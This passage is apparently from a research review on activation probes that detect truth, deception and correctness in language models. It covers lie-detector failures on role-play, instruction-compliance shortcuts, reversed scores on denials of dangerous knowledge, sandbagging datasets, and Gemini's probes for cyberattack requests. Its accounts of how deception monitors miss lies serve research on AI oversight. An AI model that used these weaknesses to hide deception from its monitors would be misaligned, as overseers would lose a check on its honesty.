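Ying and colleagues compared five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: truth by definition, facts about the world, logical truth, truth within a work of fiction, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind had an AUROC above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the other four.

Probes transferred badly between these statements and two datasets of lies. One contained the sycophantic lies that truth probes had failed to detect. The other contained true and false statements placed after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The prompt calls for false statements, so the researchers labelled the true ones as lies. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the other kinds of truth, well below chance.

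The labels probably explain much of this result. A probe that had learned to detect whether statements are true would give true statements low scores, because they count as lies in its training data, and its AUROC on ordinary facts would be close to 0. A probe that had learned whether a statement fits the prompt should have an AUROC close to 1, since ordinary prompts call for true statements. The actual AUROC is between the two but closer to 0, so it isn't good evidence that the model encodes truth differently in the two settings.

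Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on every one. Because "true" and "honest" have opposite labels when the model plays a dishonest person, the probe can't have detected truth alone. It may have found a direction for whether a statement is what the situation calls for, or it may have combined several separate signals.

For example, Azizian and colleagues combined probes trained separately on their seven sets of questions by adding up the probes' weights. The combined probe did about as well as one probe trained on all seven sets, and only slightly worse than separate probes for each set.

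### Facts that change during a conversation

The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues reported in January 2026 also occurred outside the conversation about chakras. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the non-factual answer from its score for the factual one, then added up the differences. A positive total means the probe scores factual answers higher overall.

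In another conversation, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. At the start, the probe scored denials that the model has subjective experiences as more factual than claims that it does. By the end, it scored the claims as more factual. The probe's results on general science questions stayed roughly the same. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about its consciousness, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

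Replaying a finished transcript had much the same effect as letting the model write its own replies. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, the scores switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. This suggests that the representations follow the role the model is playing, and that the model still has the facts it knew at the start.

The similar reversal on questions about chakras is the clearer case, because the correct answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute. The reversals were also somewhat stronger in the 27-billion-parameter model than in the 12-billion-parameter one. More capable models may therefore represent truth more consistently across simple sentences but less consistently over a conversation. The evidence for lower consistency over a conversation comes from few conversations and one family of models.

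### The prompts used to train deception probes

A deception probe should detect whether a model is misleading someone, rather than whether a statement is false. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a common way to train one in 2025. They gave a model the same fact twice, once after telling it to be honest and once after telling it to be deceptive. They left out the last five tokens of the fact when training the probe, so it has to learn from the effect of the instruction.

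Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B. They varied the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens, then calculated how much of the variation in the probes' scores came from each.

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
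| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. On Gemma they tried only three layers, all from the middle of the model or later, while the instructions ranged from white lies to forgery. They also calculated the percentages from just 150 test examples in three datasets. Still, the result is similar in two quite different models, and it shows that a probe can depend heavily on a part of its training data that researchers might consider minor.

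The researchers then tested probes for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment and exaggeration, on ten datasets. A probe with the original instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose using separate examples, reached 0.721. When they instead chose the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset after seeing the results, the mean was 0.797.

The larger gain comes partly from this choice, since the best of 16 scores will usually be above average even if the differences are random. Natarajan and colleagues checked this by choosing a probe on one half of each dataset and testing it on the other half. The chosen probe was also the best on the second half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. Most of the differences between probes are therefore probably real, but choosing a probe in advance would give a smaller gain.

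A second check used newly generated examples of each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Many of the probes did well on several of the same kinds, and some probes' scores were highly correlated. This suggests that different kinds of deception share a few signals rather than each having its own.

On a dataset of prompts that pressure the model to lie, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than chance. In a similar example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson asked about faults in the 737 MAX, and the probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe reacts when the model says something improper for its role, as the truthful answer was in this example.

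### Lies about dangerous knowledge

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found an even clearer reversal. They trained probes on DolusChat, a collection of paired honest and dishonest replies, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. Their main model was Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. These are the AUROCs of a linear probe about two thirds of the way through the model:

| Kind of lie | AUROC |
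|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about the model, for example that it is human | 0.84 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question about dangerous knowledge | 0.31 |
| Denying that it has dangerous knowledge | 0.13 |

The researchers also asked the model whether its last response was deceptive and probed the activations after this question. A probe trained this way on DolusChat scored 0.12 on denials of dangerous knowledge, while one trained on the same kind of activations from the denials themselves scored 0.95. The activations clearly contained the relevant information, but the DolusChat probe tended to rate deceptive responses as less deceptive than honest ones.

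Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to ordinary fabrications, but the scores don't establish this. The probe could instead have learned a shortcut that gives reversed scores on the new data. The reversal was weaker on Gemma-2-27B, where the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.35.

More varied training data didn't help. DolusChat contains fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and a probe trained on all three was not the best on any of the four kinds of lie. This is consistent with the success of the joint probe in Ying and colleagues' experiments, because that probe was trained on examples from every dataset they tested it on.

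### Role-play

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) provides the most direct test for shortcuts. The published dataset contains 8,916 responses by three models to questions with known answers. Each model answered once as a normal assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as a normal assistant.

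They tested eight earlier probes, along with a version of one that they had adapted to chat. Most seemed to work at first. On Llama 3.3 70B, seven of the nine had an AUROC above 0.6, and six were above 0.86. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed a normal one, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both true and false answers after the same character prompt.

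They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks an instruction. For example, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe scores the correct answer "(13)" and the wrong answer "[11]". The probe should score "(13)" higher if it detects truth and "[11]" higher if it detects compliance with instructions.

| What the probe trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
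|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories about characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New training data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance. The exception scored 0.956, but only 0.196 on the original role-play data. Compliance and truth usually go together, because developers train models to be honest and most prompts ask for correct answers. The probes' training data rarely included cases where the two differed.

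The last row of the table shows that the failures were avoidable. For the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added training questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so the true answer was always the disobedient one. The probe's perfect score on the compliance test isn't surprising, since they designed the training data for this purpose. Its high scores on role-play are more impressive, because the training data contained no such characters. Detecting disobedience alone wouldn't explain the score with separate prompts, where the true and false answers both complied with their prompts.

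Sensitivity to compliance could also explain the reversed scores on dangerous knowledge. Safety training discourages models from offering such knowledge, so a denial may look compliant and an honest admission may not. The DolusChat probe scored lowest on the compliance test, which fits this explanation, but the two studies used different models and neither tested the connection directly.

Compliance doesn't fully explain the results. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on the compliance test and on two similar tests, one for likely answers and one for a character's private beliefs, but it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. Either the probe relied on another shortcut or the model represents truth differently when it plays a character.

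### Shortcuts or several encodings?

When a probe fails on a new dataset, it may have learned a shortcut, or the model may encode truth in more than one way. For the deception probes, shortcuts are the better explanation. Changing the training data fixed most of the failures on role-play without changing the model, and the compliance test identified a specific shortcut. The results on negation also suggest shortcuts, at least in the early layers.

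The evidence for several encodings comes mainly from Ying and colleagues and from Lampinen and colleagues. Ying and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe on all their datasets and removed its direction from the activations. After removing these general directions and others that several datasets shared, they could still train probes that were accurate on a single dataset but close to chance on all the others.

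Local encodings of truth in the model would produce this result, but so would shortcuts. A language model wrote most of the statements and may have left different clues in each set. The researchers therefore tested whether the directions affect the model's behaviour. They added the directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. On average, the local directions raised this ratio by about 5%, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%.

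A clue in the wording of the training statements shouldn't improve answers to unrelated questions, so the model probably uses some of the local directions. But the effects were small and mostly made the model more confident in answers it already favoured. The test also suited directions from factual datasets, and the direction for sycophantic lies made the answers worse.

Ying and colleagues also compared base models with the chat versions that developers made by training them further. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version. For Llama-8B, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The further training must have changed how the models represent these examples. It may have changed the encoding of truth itself, or only another feature the probes relied on.

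The reversals during a conversation are the strongest evidence that a model's encoding can change, since the weights, the probe and the questions all stay the same. But the probe could have relied on a shortcut, namely whether an answer fits the model's current role. Repeating a test like the one with square brackets at several points in a conversation would help to distinguish between these explanations.

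Some of the disagreement is about what a truth probe should detect. Ying and colleagues label a true statement as a lie if the model says it while playing a dishonest character, because the prompt called for a false one. Von Klinski and colleagues label the statement that the Earth is round as honest even when the model is playing a flat-earther. No probe can satisfy both definitions, so a low score on one of these datasets may only mean that the probe's training data used the other definition.

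## What makes a probe's result more likely to carry over to new data?

Von Klinski and colleagues fixed most of their lie detector's failures by changing its training examples. Other researchers have changed the probe instead, such as by using a different layer. The best-supported remedy is training data that covers the kinds of example the probe will be used on later. Changes to the probe usually recover only part of the lost performance, and some make it worse. Many of these changes make little difference on ordinary held-out examples, so researchers need to test on new datasets to tell which ones work.

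### Covering more kinds of example

Researchers now use language models to generate much of the training data for probes, so they can make as many examples as they want. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured how many examples help. The main probes used activations from Gemma-3-27B to classify conversations by three properties: whether the situation is high-stakes, whether the assistant's reply could harm a person, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. Checkervarty trained them on 10 to 590 generated conversations and tested them on 14 other datasets.

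To compare the results, Checkervarty fitted a curve for the AUROC after n training examples:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)).

Here L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets how steeply it rises. When n = m, the denominator is 2, so the probe has made half its total gain. Checkervarty calls m the half-gain size.

| Property | Kinds of conversation | Median half-gain size | Trained on one kind, tested on the others (generated data) | The same with real data |
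|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 4 | 22 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 4 | 22 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 6 | 164 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Instruction-following needed far more data than the other two properties, mainly because training on one kind of example transferred poorly to other kinds. Training a probe on unjustified refusals, for example, does little to help it with replies that ignore a new document. Within a single kind, instruction-following was about as easy to learn as the other properties. When all the generated training examples were of the same kind as the test collection, the half-gain size was about 11 for instruction-following and 7 for the other two.

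A researcher can measure this transfer on generated data alone, before seeing any data from the probe's eventual use. If there are K kinds and the average AUROC between them is T, Checkervarty estimates that a mixed training set must be larger than a single-kind one by a factor of

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

R is 1 when transfer is perfect (T = 1). It rises to K when transfer is at chance (T = 0.5), so each kind then needs its own full set. For the real instruction data, the formula gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The formula is a rough guide, since its estimates were within a factor of two of the measured values for 12 of 14 collections with real data but only 8 of 13 with generated data.

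Adding training conversations didn't make up for a poor match with the test data. When the generating models received only a definition of instruction-following and an example, probes trained on 590 conversations had an average AUROC of 0.71. With one of the four generating models, the AUROC fell from 0.78 at 80 conversations to 0.71 at 590. Giving the models a description of the kinds of conversation in the test collections raised the average to 0.84, still well below the 0.98 of probes trained on real data from those collections.

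That description requires knowing what the test data look like. Checkervarty also used real conversations from the same sources as the test collections to decide when to stop training. A probe will probably do worse on kinds of conversation that nobody anticipated.

Ramaswamy and colleagues instead recommend choosing probing data that resembles the probed model's training data. Researchers had mostly picked image sets because they came with concept labels. The advice is sensible for finding out what a neuron does on the images its model was trained on. But they compared only two image sets and didn't test whether the more similar one gave more accurate names for neurons. They also conclude that an explanation holds only for images like those in the probing dataset. By that reasoning, a probe for medical photographs should be trained on medical photographs, whatever the model was trained on.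 The advice also rules out very little probing data for a language model trained on much of the web.

### Choosing the layer, tokens and labels

Stacey and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's output is correct, and released their tests as a library called ProbeDrift. Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). It involves removing the answers one at a time, starting with those the probe rates least reliable, and tracking the average correctness of the rest. The area under this curve is then compared with the areas for a random order and a perfect one:

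PRR = (area for the probe − area for a random order) / (area for a perfect order − area for a random order).

For example, suppose two answers are right and two are wrong. A perfect order removes both wrong answers first, so the share of right answers goes from 1/2 to 2/3, 1 and 1, with a mean of 19/24. A random order has a mean of 1/2. If a probe removes a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one, the shares are 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 1, with a mean of 2/3. With these means as the areas, the probe's PRR is (2/3 − 1/2) / (19/24 − 1/2) = 4/7, or about 0.57. A PRR of 0 means the probe's order is no better than a random one.

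The detailed comparisons used a small neural network as the probe and covered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of questions. In one out-of-distribution test, the probe was trained on a range of datasets that excluded the test dataset. In the other, it was trained only on a different task, such as summarising articles.

| What the probe read | Same dataset | One dataset left out | Different task |
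|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, averaged over the answer | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Last layer, averaged over the answer | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | about 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Middle layer, averaged over question and answer | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

On familiar data, probes on the last layer did only slightly worse than probes on the middle layer, but they did no better than chance when trained on a different task. Averaging over the answer also had almost no advantage over using the last token until the task changed. More complex probes were not much more robust, and linear probes were sometimes less robust, depending on how the researchers trained them.

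Varied training data helped here too. With the number of examples fixed at 1,800, probes trained on several datasets from a different task did better on short-answer questions than probes trained on a single dataset from the same task. The PRRs were 0.35 versus 0.26 on Llama, and 0.30 versus 0.11 on Gemma.

The labelling method made a large difference for long answers. Stacey and colleagues scored correctness either with AlignScore, a program that checks factual agreement with a reference answer, or with a language model as judge. Probes trained on the judge's labels had a PRR of −0.08 when tested on AlignScore's labels, even on the same datasets. A probe can therefore seem not to transfer when only the labelling method has changed.

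The researchers also compared the middle-layer probe with a strong baseline that needs no training, the probability the model gives to its own answer. On short answers from Llama, this baseline had a PRR of 0.57. The probe had a PRR of 0.63 on familiar data, but only 0.46 with one dataset left out and 0.35 after training on a different task. The researchers then combined the two, relying more on the baseline for examples further from the training data. The combination worked better than the probe alone, but only matched the baseline under the larger shifts. For long answers, the baseline was useless, with a PRR of −0.01.

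Probes can carry over much more easily when the new data is closer to the training data. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe that predicts correctness worked almost as well on olympiad problems when trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, as when trained on olympiad problems. Both datasets are mathematics, so this is a milder test than moving from summaries to questions.

### Restricting what the probe can use

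*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with logistic regression on the original activations. On eight tasks whose test sets were shifted by changes such as translation or altered names, logistic regression usually transferred better. The reason to test sparse autoencoder features is that a probe might do better with access to fewer features if shortcuts cause poor transfer, and these features seem suited to that because they often have a recognisable meaning.

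When the task was to detect the phrase "living room", a single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. The researchers also had a language model rank features by relevance and dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three tasks, much less than the shift in data had lowered it. The probe therefore did worse mainly because relevant features stopped working, rather than because it used irrelevant ones.

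Whether probes carry over better when trained on autoencoder features or on the original activations depends on the model. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts and tested them on datasets left out of training. Probes on the original activations did better on Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUROC of 0.912 compared with 0.838, but probes on autoencoder features did better on Gemma-3-27B, with 76.2% accuracy compared with 68.3%.

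In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-play examples of deception and restricted the probes to principal components selected from the first 100. Principal components are uncorrelated directions in the activations, ordered by how much the training examples vary along them.

They first added components one by one, keeping whichever most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. This shows how well a probe trained on role-play could do with the right components, but it isn't a fair test of transfer. They then tried to choose components without those labels. For each component, a language model compared the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values and rated how likely the contrast was to generalise.

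| New dataset | All activations | Components chosen by the language model | Components chosen with the new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging (deliberately poor performance) | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The role-play data was therefore enough to find a direction that transfers, but ordinary training didn't find it. The language model's choices closed 78% of the gap on the first dataset and 25% on the second. On a third dataset, the ordinary probe scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The method is promising, but the evidence comes from one model and one training dataset.

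Deleting directions that reveal which dataset a prompt came from has worked less well. When Fomin removed the 16 most revealing directions, average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, though it rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. The deleted directions apparently also carried information about whether a prompt was malicious. Fomin tried six other standard fixes, including giving some examples more weight, and the best gained only 0.7 points.

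### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) presents probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google now uses. Most of the training prompts were short, but some test prompts were around a million tokens long, with a harmful request before, after or inside a large amount of code.

A common kind of linear probe scores every token and takes the mean, so it can easily miss a short request in a long prompt. Suppose a request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and the probe flags any prompt with a mean above 0. The probe flags the request on its own, because the mean is 5. If the prompt also contains 99,900 ordinary tokens that score −1 each, the mean falls to (500 − 99,900)/100,000, or about −1, and the probe misses the request.

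An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but a lot of ordinary text can still outweigh the request. Kramár and colleagues therefore computed the weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and used the highest average. They also tried using the highest-scoring single tokens.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
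|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Attention, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention, highest single tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |

The window probe handled long prompts almost as well as the attention probe trained on them, without the 22-fold increase in training resources. Scoring tokens individually caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, probably because a longer text gives more chances for one token to score highly.

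Multi-turn attacks, in which the user's intent becomes clear only over several messages, remained difficult to detect. The window probe missed about a quarter of them. The single-token probe missed few but flagged most harmless conversations about security. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, so more might have helped. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data.

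The table probably understates how well linear probes can perform. On other classification tasks, the researchers' linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, while standard logistic regression reached about 0.95. The researchers attribute the gap to training settings designed for larger probes. The miss rates also depend on the chosen threshold.

On those other tasks, where training and test data came from the same source, the plain attention probe scored slightly higher than the window probe (0.983 vs. 0.979). Someone who tested the probes only on such data would therefore have favoured the plain attention probe, even though it missed 88% of long attacks.

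### A protocol for testing transfer

Fomin's main experiment shows how much an ordinary test can overstate a probe's performance on new data. The probe for malicious prompts had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits of the pooled data, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found a similar drop with 29 datasets, from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 for five kinds of probe.

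Accuracy dropped partly because 11 of Fomin's 17 test datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the source was enough to predict the label. But accuracy also fell on one evenly balanced dataset, from 94.5% to 69.1%.

A researcher with several datasets could test a probe as follows:

1. Collect datasets that label the same property but come from different sources. Each should contain both classes, and no two should share near-identical examples.
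2. Put at least one whole dataset aside for the final test.
3. Choose the layer, the tokens and the type of probe using the other datasets. Leave out each of these in turn and keep the settings that work best on the data left out.
4. Train a separate probe on each of these datasets and test it on all of them. Show every result in a table.
5. Run the same tests with simple baselines, such as text length, word counts and the model's own confidence.
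6. Test the chosen probe once on the dataset put aside. Report its AUROC and its error rates at a threshold fixed in advance.

With only one dataset, an easy-to-hard split like those of Kunz and Kuhlmann is a weaker substitute.

The third step matters because the best setting varies between datasets. When Fomin moved the probe from the last token of the user's message to a later token, accuracy rose from 43% to 65% on HarmBench but fell from 71% to 29% on a set of email attacks. Choosing the best setting for each test dataset would exaggerate how well a probe transfers. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by using a separate dataset to choose among 480 probes. It also compares probes with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens.

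The table in the fourth step might look like this, with invented AUROCs:

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| The two other datasets | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

The diagonal from A to C shows ordinary performance. A probe trained on dataset C scores 0.94 on it, so C isn't hard in itself, but probes trained on A and B don't work on it. The average of the last row, 0.79, doesn't show this. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gives a real example, in which one type of probe had an overall AUROC of 0.83 across domains on a Qwen model, but only 0.58 for the worst pair. A probe trained on all the datasets together, like the one Ying and colleagues trained on every kind of truth, would still need to be tested on a new dataset.

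AUROC and error rates can disagree because a probe may still rank examples correctly when its scores shift. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), probes predicted the positions of animals in images. After the researchers centred the activations for each visual style, predictions in a new style still had a correlation of about 0.76 with the true positions. But their scale was so wrong that R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, fell as low as −58.8. Rescaling the predictions using half of the new data raised R² to 0.16 and 0.31. Fomin's AUROC of 0.912 may partly reflect such shifts, since it pools scores from separately trained probes.

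The spread across datasets matters as much as the average. On Fomin's 17 datasets, accuracy ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, with a mean of 80.6% and a standard deviation of about 16 points. The published 95% confidence interval for the AUROC is narrow (0.911 to 0.915) because the number of prompts is large. It is little help in predicting results on a new dataset, where accuracy could easily be 16 points above or below the mean.

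A probe can do well on every left-out dataset by using a shortcut that all the datasets share. For example, leaving out one dataset at a time might not have revealed that the lie detectors were sensitive to compliance with instructions. Fomin warns that this test is too lenient when the datasets were built in similar ways. Leaving out a whole category, such as every dataset of malicious emails, is stricter, but it covers only categories the researcher thought of.

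When a probe does poorly on new data, the score alone doesn't explain why. Fomin identified 14 autoencoder features that seemed to be shortcuts, but removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, so they can't be the whole explanation. Even if a probe transferred perfectly, that wouldn't show that the model uses the property it detects.

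## What does an average accuracy leave out about a single example?

Testing a probe on more datasets gives researchers more averages, but they still can't tell from these averages what happens on any one example. Suppose a probe for tense is 90% accurate, and a researcher is interested in the sentence "they cut the budget", whose verb looks the same in the past and the present. Beyond the probe's accuracy, the researcher needs separate evidence that the probe is right about this sentence, that the model uses tense when processing it, and that removing the information about tense would affect the model's output here as much as it does on average.

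### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two yes-or-no probes that are each 90% accurate on the same 1,000 examples make 100 mistakes each. If they share k of these mistakes, they disagree on

2 × (100 − k)

examples. Probes that make exactly the same mistakes never disagree, while probes that share none disagree on 200 examples. If the mistakes were independent, the probes would share about 10 and disagree on about 180. Two probes with the same score can therefore give opposite answers for up to a fifth of the examples.

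A probe with 90% average accuracy has a 90% chance of being right about a new example drawn at random from the same population as the test set. That chance may be very different once we know what kind of example it is, because the average combines groups with different accuracies. Researchers can check which test examples the probe got right because those examples have labels, but papers usually publish only the average, and new examples have no labels.

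Even a correct prediction can be luck. Suppose the probe can read the property from the activations of 800 examples and guesses on the other 200. It gets about 100 of those right, for an accuracy of about 90%. About one in nine of its correct predictions is a lucky guess, and the accuracy doesn't show which ones.

### When the probe and the model disagree

Researchers often compare a probe's accuracy with the accuracy of the model's own answers. If the probe does better, they may conclude that the model encodes correct answers that it fails to give. Suppose that the probe is right on 90% of examples and the model on 80%. These averages are compatible with very different overlaps:

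| | Most overlap | Independent mistakes | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| Only the probe right | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| Only the model right | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 10% | 2% | 0% |

In every column, the second row exceeds the third by ten points. The two averages determine only this difference, not how often the probe is right when the model is wrong or which examples those are.

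Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, therefore compared probes and models question by question. They used two older language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In one of their examples, a model gives a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while a linear probe on its activations favours "no". These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

| Dataset | Model's answers | Probe | Both combined |
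|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The researchers sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the model were. In what they call confabulation, the model is confident in a wrong answer and the probe is unsure. In "deception", both are confident and only the probe is right. The researchers took this term from earlier work and don't claim that the models intended to deceive. In a third kind, heterogeneity, the probe does better on some groups of questions and the model on others.

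Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors on it. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. A weighted average of the model's and the probe's probabilities was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six comparisons, so the model's answers contained some information that the probe missed.

The comparison also favoured the probe, because it had trained on labelled examples while the model answered without any. After the researchers trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, it was 6.9% more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, though slightly less accurate on BoolQ. On CREAK, the models' original answers were close to chance, and the researchers think better prompts would probably have changed the results.

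Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, made a similar comparison with newer models. They also published how often the probe and the model chose the same option. This makes it possible to calculate a range for the share of questions on which only the probe was right. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, the results include:

| Questions | Model right | Probe right | Same option | Only the probe right |
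|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 47.8% | 50.3% | 60.3% | 2.5–21% |
| Humanities (MMLU) | 59.9% | 62.5% | 78.5% | 2.6–12% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 58.8% | 80.1% | 61.8% | 21–30% |

The probe's advantage is about the same in maths and the humanities, but the probe disagrees with the model almost twice as often in maths. The probe and the model disagree at similar rates in maths and on TruthfulQA, but the probe's advantage is much larger on TruthfulQA. The ranges are wide because the probe and the model can also choose different wrong options.

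Park and colleagues count every disagreement as part of a gap between the model's knowledge and its answers. This gives the probe too much credit, because the model may be right and the probe wrong on up to 19% of the maths questions. When they changed Qwen's activations to bring its answers closer to the probe's, agreement on maths rose by 8.5 points but accuracy rose by only 1.8. On TruthfulQA, where the probe had a large advantage over the model, a similar change to a Llama model raised agreement by 15.5 points and accuracy by 16.8.

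### Looking only at the model's mistakes

Another approach is to measure the probe's accuracy only on examples that the model gets wrong. *Legible Failures* did this with prompts that paired eight nouns with eight actions, continued with random text, and ended with a question about one noun. Across the 14 models with enough mistakes to analyse, the probe's median accuracy on the failed prompts was 29%, compared with 12.5% for choosing one of the eight actions at random.

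This is good evidence that the activations often contain the right action when the model gives a wrong one. But suppose the probe could read the action in 19% of the failed prompts and guessed at random among the eight actions in the rest. It would be right in 29% of the failed prompts, and about a third of its correct predictions would be lucky guesses. The paper notes that the average "identifies no individual trial" in which the model had encoded the right answer.

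Comparing the probe with the model still helps find likely mistakes. The paper's error detector uses the probe's confidence as a positive score if the probe and the model agree, and as a negative score if they disagree. Its AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, while using the probe's confidence alone raised AUROC by only 0.003.

An overall score can also hide a difference that appears only on some questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. On full test sets, probes trained on a different model's activations often did as well as probes trained on the model's own. This could suggest that the model's own activations contain no special information about whether it will succeed.

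However, the models in each pair were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so signs that one model would succeed could also predict the other's success. The researchers also tested the same probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models got right. All the probes did much worse on these questions, but a model's own activations gave better predictions on factual questions in all nine comparisons. This advantage was modest and was mostly not visible in the results on the full test sets. In maths, a model's own activations gave no advantage.

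Such subsets are often small. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested probes on cases where a model's explanation of its action didn't match the labelled reason. Each version of the model had only about 85 such cases, so an accuracy near 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from individual cases.

### A score for one question

Marking a model's answer to a question right or wrong leaves out how the model ranks the other possible answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives each question its own score, K, which works like an AUROC for that question's possible answers.

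One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The researchers ranked six possible answers by the probability that Google's Gemma 2 9B would give them, and then by a probe's score:

| Answer | Right? | Model's probability | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
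| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |

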